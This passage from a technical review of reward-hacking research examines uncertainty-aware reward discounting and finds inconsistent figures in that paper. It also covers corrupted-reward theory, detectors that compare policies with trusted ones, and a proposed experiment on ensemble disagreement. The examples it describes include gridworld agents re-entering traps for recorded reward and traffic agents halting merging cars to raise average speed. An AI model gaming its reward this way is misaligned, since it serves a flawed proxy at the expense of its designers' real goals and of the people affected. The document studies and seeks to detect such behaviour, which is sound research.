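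Outside quality measures also help here, provided they measure the true outcome. A second copy of the reward log would contain the same $\delta$, whereas patient complaints or the owner's ratings could reveal it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces an agent's reward where its ensemble disagrees and where human ratings vary widely.

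## A gridworld test of value disagreement as a sign of a bad reward

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* also makes the most direct claim that disagreement among Q-functions can protect an agent from a bad reward. Its author, Disha Singha, reports that discounting uncertain values cut visits to deceptive states by up to 93.6 per cent. This is surprising because all the Q-functions share any error in the recorded reward, so the error cancels out of the differences between them.

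### The score and its assumption

The agent keeps five estimates of each Q-value. Their mean is $\mu$ and their standard deviation is $\sigma_m$. Three simulated annotators also rate the reward for each action, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of their ratings. Apart from occasional random moves, the agent takes the action with the highest score

$$J(s,a)=\frac{\mu(s,a)}{1+\lambda\big(\alpha\,\sigma_m(s,a)+\beta\,\sigma_h(s,a)\big)}.$$

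With the paper's settings ($\lambda=2$, $\alpha=\beta=0.5$), the score is the mean value divided by $1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h$. An action with a mean of 10 and a disagreement of 0.5 from each source scores 5, so it ranks below an action with a mean of 6 and no disagreement.

Division raises the score when the mean is negative. A disputed action with a mean of −6 would score −3 and rank above an undisputed action worth −4. Singha assumes a positive mean in the proof that uncertainty lowers the score.

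The method rests on an assumption about the reward error, which is the proxy reward minus the true reward, written $\Delta = \hat R - R^*$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[|\Delta(s,a)|\big]\le f\big(\sigma_m(s,a),\sigma_h(s,a)\big),$$

where $f$ increases with both kinds of disagreement. This limit is useful only if $f$ is small when everyone agrees. For the hospital robot whose reward ignored the patients, the error was 10 per trip through corridor A, while disagreement shrank towards zero. Any $f$ that covers this case has to allow an error of 10 even where there is no disagreement. The inequality also sets only an upper limit, so a disputed reward may be perfectly correct.

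The paper proves that learning converges for a version of the agent that multiplies each reward by a fixed weight, but the agent in the experiments divides whole Q-values by quantities that change during training. Convergence would not show that the reward is right for either version.

### The traps and the ablation

The main tests used grids of 6 by 6, 8 by 8 and 10 by 10 cells, with one, two and three traps respectively. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and an ordinary step gives −0.1. Entering a trap gives a recorded reward of 4, although the true objective penalizes it. The agent can leave a trap and step back in for another 4. On the smallest grid, the trap is six moves from the start and an episode lasts at most 40 steps, so the agent can enter the trap up to 18 times.

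An ablation study removes parts of a method to find out which ones matter. Singha compared six versions on the smallest grid:

| Version | Trap hits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16.2 |
| Q-disagreement measured but not used | 14.8 |
| Both kinds of disagreement measured but not used | 13.5 |
| Discounting by annotator disagreement alone | 9 |
| Discounting by Q-disagreement alone | 4 |
| Discounting by both | 0 |

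Discounting by disagreement among Q-value estimates alone, without help from the annotators, removed three quarters of the trap hits.

### Where the disagreement came from

According to the paper's appendix, all three annotators' ratings are centred on the true reward. Two annotators have noise with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3 in every cell, while the third has a standard deviation of 0.2 in ordinary cells and 1.0 in traps. These numbers imply that annotator disagreement, $\sigma_h$, is typically about 0.6 in traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so the simulation's design already marks the traps for the agent. If the third annotator were erratic at the goal instead, the agent would discount the goal. If all three annotators consistently overrated the traps, $\sigma_h$ would give no warning.

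The average of the ratings is a much better signal than their spread. If the ratings are centred on the true reward, their average at a trap is negative, give or take about 0.35, while the recorded reward there is 4. Training the agent on the average rating would remove the trap without any measure of uncertainty.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) explains why information of this kind is necessary. It considers rewards between 0 and 1 that may reach the agent distorted. For every true reward function $R$ and distortion, another distortion turns the opposite function, $1-R$, into the same observed rewards, so the agent's history is identical in both cases, as with the miscounted bomb in Deep Sea. Without further assumptions, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

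The agent can do better if it can learn about a state's reward while in other states. If at most $q$ states distort what the agent observes, a majority vote over reports from more than $2q$ states gives the true reward. Likewise, three annotators are enough if only one is unreliable.

The Q-functions have no such information, since they learn from the recorded 4. Their effect probably arises because disagreement causes the discount, which then preserves the disagreement. Early in training, the agent has seldom entered the trap, so the estimates differ and the score is low. The agent then stays away and collects little data that could bring the estimates together. The hospital robot that stopped using corridor A remained uncertain for the same reason.

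The size of the discount for disagreement supports this explanation. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, stepping in and out of the trap for the rest of an episode has a recorded value of about 34. Heading for the goal from there is worth about 8 if the goal is in the opposite corner. The agent will prefer the goal only if the combined disagreement about the trap is above 3. The paper gives an annotator disagreement of about 1.25 at the trap under noisy supervision, which would lower the trap's score only to 15. Disagreement among the Q-functions therefore has to add about 2 more, and it would stop doing so once they had learned the recorded reward well.

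According to the appendix, Q-disagreement at the trap decreases as the agent becomes familiar with it, while annotator disagreement stays high. In a comparison with another ensemble method, Singha also attributes failures to Q-functions that agree on a manipulated reward. Both observations are what one would expect if Q-disagreement measures unfamiliarity.

The paper does not report disagreement at harmless cells that the agent visited as rarely as the trap. Suppose the grid also had a bonus cell that really was worth 4, as far from the start as the trap. After the same number of visits to each cell, the Q-functions would have been trained on the same recorded rewards from both and would probably disagree about them equally. An agent that avoided the trap because of this disagreement would also miss the bonus.

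### Figures that do not fit together

Two of the paper's tables give trap counts for the last 100 episodes on the 10 by 10 grid. In one, the discounting agent has 10 hits and the baseline has 141. In the other, the discounting agent has 274 and the baseline has 4,289.5.

The rewards in the second table suggest that none of the agents completed the task. Suppose every episode lasts 100 steps, each trap visit gives 4, every other step gives −0.1 and nobody reaches the goal. The discounting agent's 2.74 visits per episode then give

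$$2.74\times 4-97.26\times 0.1=1.23,$$

which is exactly its reported mean reward. The same calculation reproduces the mean rewards of the other four methods to two decimal places. The paper gives a limit of 80 steps for this grid, so the episodes seem to have been longer than stated. The discounting agent avoided most trap visits, but apparently without ever getting to the goal.

The returns on the 6 by 6 grid are also inconsistent. The paper defines the alignment gap as the absolute difference between the observed and the true return. For the discounting agent, it reports an observed return of 9.1 and a true return of −4.0, which implies a gap of 13.1, but it lists the gap as 3.2. Averaging over runs can't explain this, because the average of absolute differences is never smaller than the absolute difference between the averages. The two returns also correspond to different behaviour. An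 agent that takes the shortest route to the opposite corner gets 9.1 (nine step penalties plus the goal reward), while an agent that never reaches the goal gets −4.0 (forty step penalties).

The tests with simulated walking robots have a different weakness. Singha took a return of about 42 as the aligned level for the one-legged Hopper robot and counted higher returns as signs of exploitation. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) compared seven methods on the same task, and their average returns ranged from 533 to 3,498. Unless the scales differ, the reference robot barely hops, and a method could match its return by learning little.

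### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

A detector can avoid using the recorded reward by comparing an agent's behaviour with a policy that people have already checked. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) proposed an early version in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine proxy rewards in four environments: road traffic, COVID response, blood glucose control and an Atari game.

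They distinguished three types of misspecification. Misweighting gives the right goals the wrong relative importance, for example by penalizing a car's acceleration too little. Ontological misspecification uses a different measure of the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time. Scope misspecification measures the right thing over too small an area, such as traffic flow on the motorway but not on local streets.

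Pan and colleagues then varied how capable the agents were, mainly by changing the size of their networks. True reward fell with five of the nine proxies as capability grew, and in four of these cases it fell suddenly. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway, and its proxy reward was average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge. Networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road, so the more numerous cars on the motorway could drive faster while those on the slip road waited indefinitely. This change was hard to predict from the trend among smaller networks.

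The COVID task comes closest to having a reward that omits a decisive factor. Its proxy reward included public health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see many signs of infection. This kept hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but would have been politically unpopular.

To detect such policies, Pan and colleagues chose a small or medium-sized network with acceptable behaviour as the trusted policy. They ran each suspect policy and repeatedly compared its action probabilities with the trusted policy's in the same situation. The detectors measured the Jensen-Shannon or Hellinger distance between the two distributions and took either the mean or the range of that distance over a run. The table gives each detector's AUC.

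| Environment and flaw | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Merging traffic, limited scope | 16 (9) | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| Merging traffic, speed for commuting time | 23 (7) | 0.527 | 0.554 | 0.714 |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.741 |
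| COVID, no political cost | 13 (6) | 0.452 | 0.595 | 0.881 |

Every detector scored below 0.6 on at least one task, and a designer would not know beforehand which one to use. The samples were also small. The COVID task had only 42 pairs of a problematic and an acceptable policy, so ranking one more pair correctly raises the AUC by 0.024. Leaving out policies with ambiguous true rewards probably made the task easier.

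The comparison can still respond to political cost, which no recorded reward includes, because people had judged the trusted policy by the true objective. But it only measures difference from the trusted policy, so it could also flag a better policy.

Newer detectors are much stronger. *RH-Detect* (2026) tested six language models as detectors of reward hacking. The top three had an AUC of about 0.96, and the weakest had 0.817. These figures pool examples from several sources, which can inflate a detector's AUC if the hacking in one source is easy to tell from the harmless behaviour in another.

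A trusted policy can also guide training. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the idea that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward under ordinary behaviour. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two rewards under a trusted policy. Let $g$ be a new policy's gain in average true reward over the trusted policy, and $\tilde g$ its gain in average proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the trusted policy. The paper proves that

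$$g\ \ge\ \frac{\tilde g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy differs from the trusted one in the states it visits and the actions it takes there. At $r=0.8$, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of half a standard deviation if $\chi^2$ is 1, but if $\chi^2$ is 4, the new policy may be worse than the trusted one.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on three of the earlier environments, among others. In the COVID task, the trusted policy had a true reward of −12.3, and training on the proxy without a penalty lowered it to −29.6. Penalizing differences in action probabilities gave −12.3, no better than the trusted policy, while penalizing differences in the states visited gave −10.7. An agent trained on the true reward reached −2.7, so the penalties prevented the damage but missed most of the possible improvement.

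Small differences in actions can add up to very different states. In the glucose simulator, giving slightly less insulin each time moved patients far outside the healthy range. This may be one reason detectors that compared only actions did poorly on some tasks.

### An experiment that would settle the question

To find out whether Q-disagreement itself responds to a bad reward, an experimenter has to hold familiarity constant. A grid with two kinds of special cell would be enough:

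| Cell | True reward | Recorded reward with the factor included | Recorded reward with the factor left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap | −4 | −4 | 4 |
| Bonus | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A script that ignores rewards would walk through the grid and enter each special cell exactly $n$ times. The experimenter would then make two copies of the log that differ only in the recorded rewards, and train an ensemble on each. Swapping the positions of the two cells between runs would cancel any effect of location. With the factor left out, the quantity of interest is

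$$G(n)=U(\text{trap},n)-U(\text{bonus},n),$$

where $U$ is the ensemble disagreement about the value of entering a cell. If disagreement flags a bad reward, $G$ should be positive and remain so at 10, 100 and 1,000 visits. If disagreement measures only familiarity, $G$ should be about zero while both terms shrink.

The bonus cell needs the same recorded reward as the trap because an unusual reward may be harder for the networks to fit, and that alone may increase their disagreement. The copy that includes the factor would check this by showing how much disagreement changes when the recorded reward at the trap changes from 4 to −4.

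A positive result seems most likely if the reward omits the factor only some of the time. Suppose there are many traps, and the log records −4 for half of them and 4 for the rest. Networks that recognize the traps as similar could extrapolate from the correct penalties to different degrees, and so disagree about the value of the wrongly rewarded traps. This case is worth testing separately, because a real reward function may well cover a factor in some situations and miss it in others.

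In a final stage, the agents would choose their own actions with the discount switched on. The experimenter would count visits to the trap cell, the bonus cell and the goal. A useful warning should reduce trap visits much more than bonus visits.

No published study appears to have made this comparison with a factor left out of the reward, but two recent ones cover parts of it. In tests by Hou and colleagues, disagreement responded to gaps in the training data. For each of 15 fixed policies, they removed one region from the data and retrained ensembles that predict safety costs. They compared these with control ensembles that had lost the same amount of data, but not from a single region. Disagreement identified the missing region better in the ensembles that had lost it, with AUC gains of 0.168 and 0.099 in two comparisons. The gains remained when the control ensembles also had noisier training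 targets.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, used matched pairs similar to the two copies of the log, but changed the physics instead of the reward. They trained three models to predict what happens when a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block. For each of 200 runs, they changed the environment, repeated the same actions from the same starting position, and compared the models' errors and disagreement with those in the original run.

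| Change | Error in the block's predicted position | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 |
| Higher friction | × 1.45 | × 1.07 |
| Different lighting, same physics | – | × 1.13 |

On the slippery floor, the models made much larger errors but disagreed less, even though the block moved further there and more movement normally went with more disagreement. When Khan and Šiljak compared only steps with similar movement, the drop in disagreement was even clearer. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2 per cent of the slippery runs, below its normal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

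The cause seems to be that the models do not use the block's motion, so they cannot disagree about it. Removing all signs of movement from the earlier images hardly changed their predictions, even though a separate classifier could often recognize the slippery floor from the same image features. This evidence comes from one task and three lightly trained models, but the test of the models' inputs gave the same result on a fully trained model. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a related limit in a similar ensemble. Disagreement ranked prediction errors well for behaviour close to the training data (correlation 0.678), but the result for random behaviour was inconclusive (0.027).

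The reward experiment would therefore need a preliminary check that the Q-networks' internal features distinguish traps from bonus cells. Khan and Šiljak's best signal, the difference between a prediction and the next observation, doubled on the slippery floor. The reward experiment would lack this signal because, at a trap with a recorded reward of 4, a well-trained Q-function predicts 4 and the agent receives 4.
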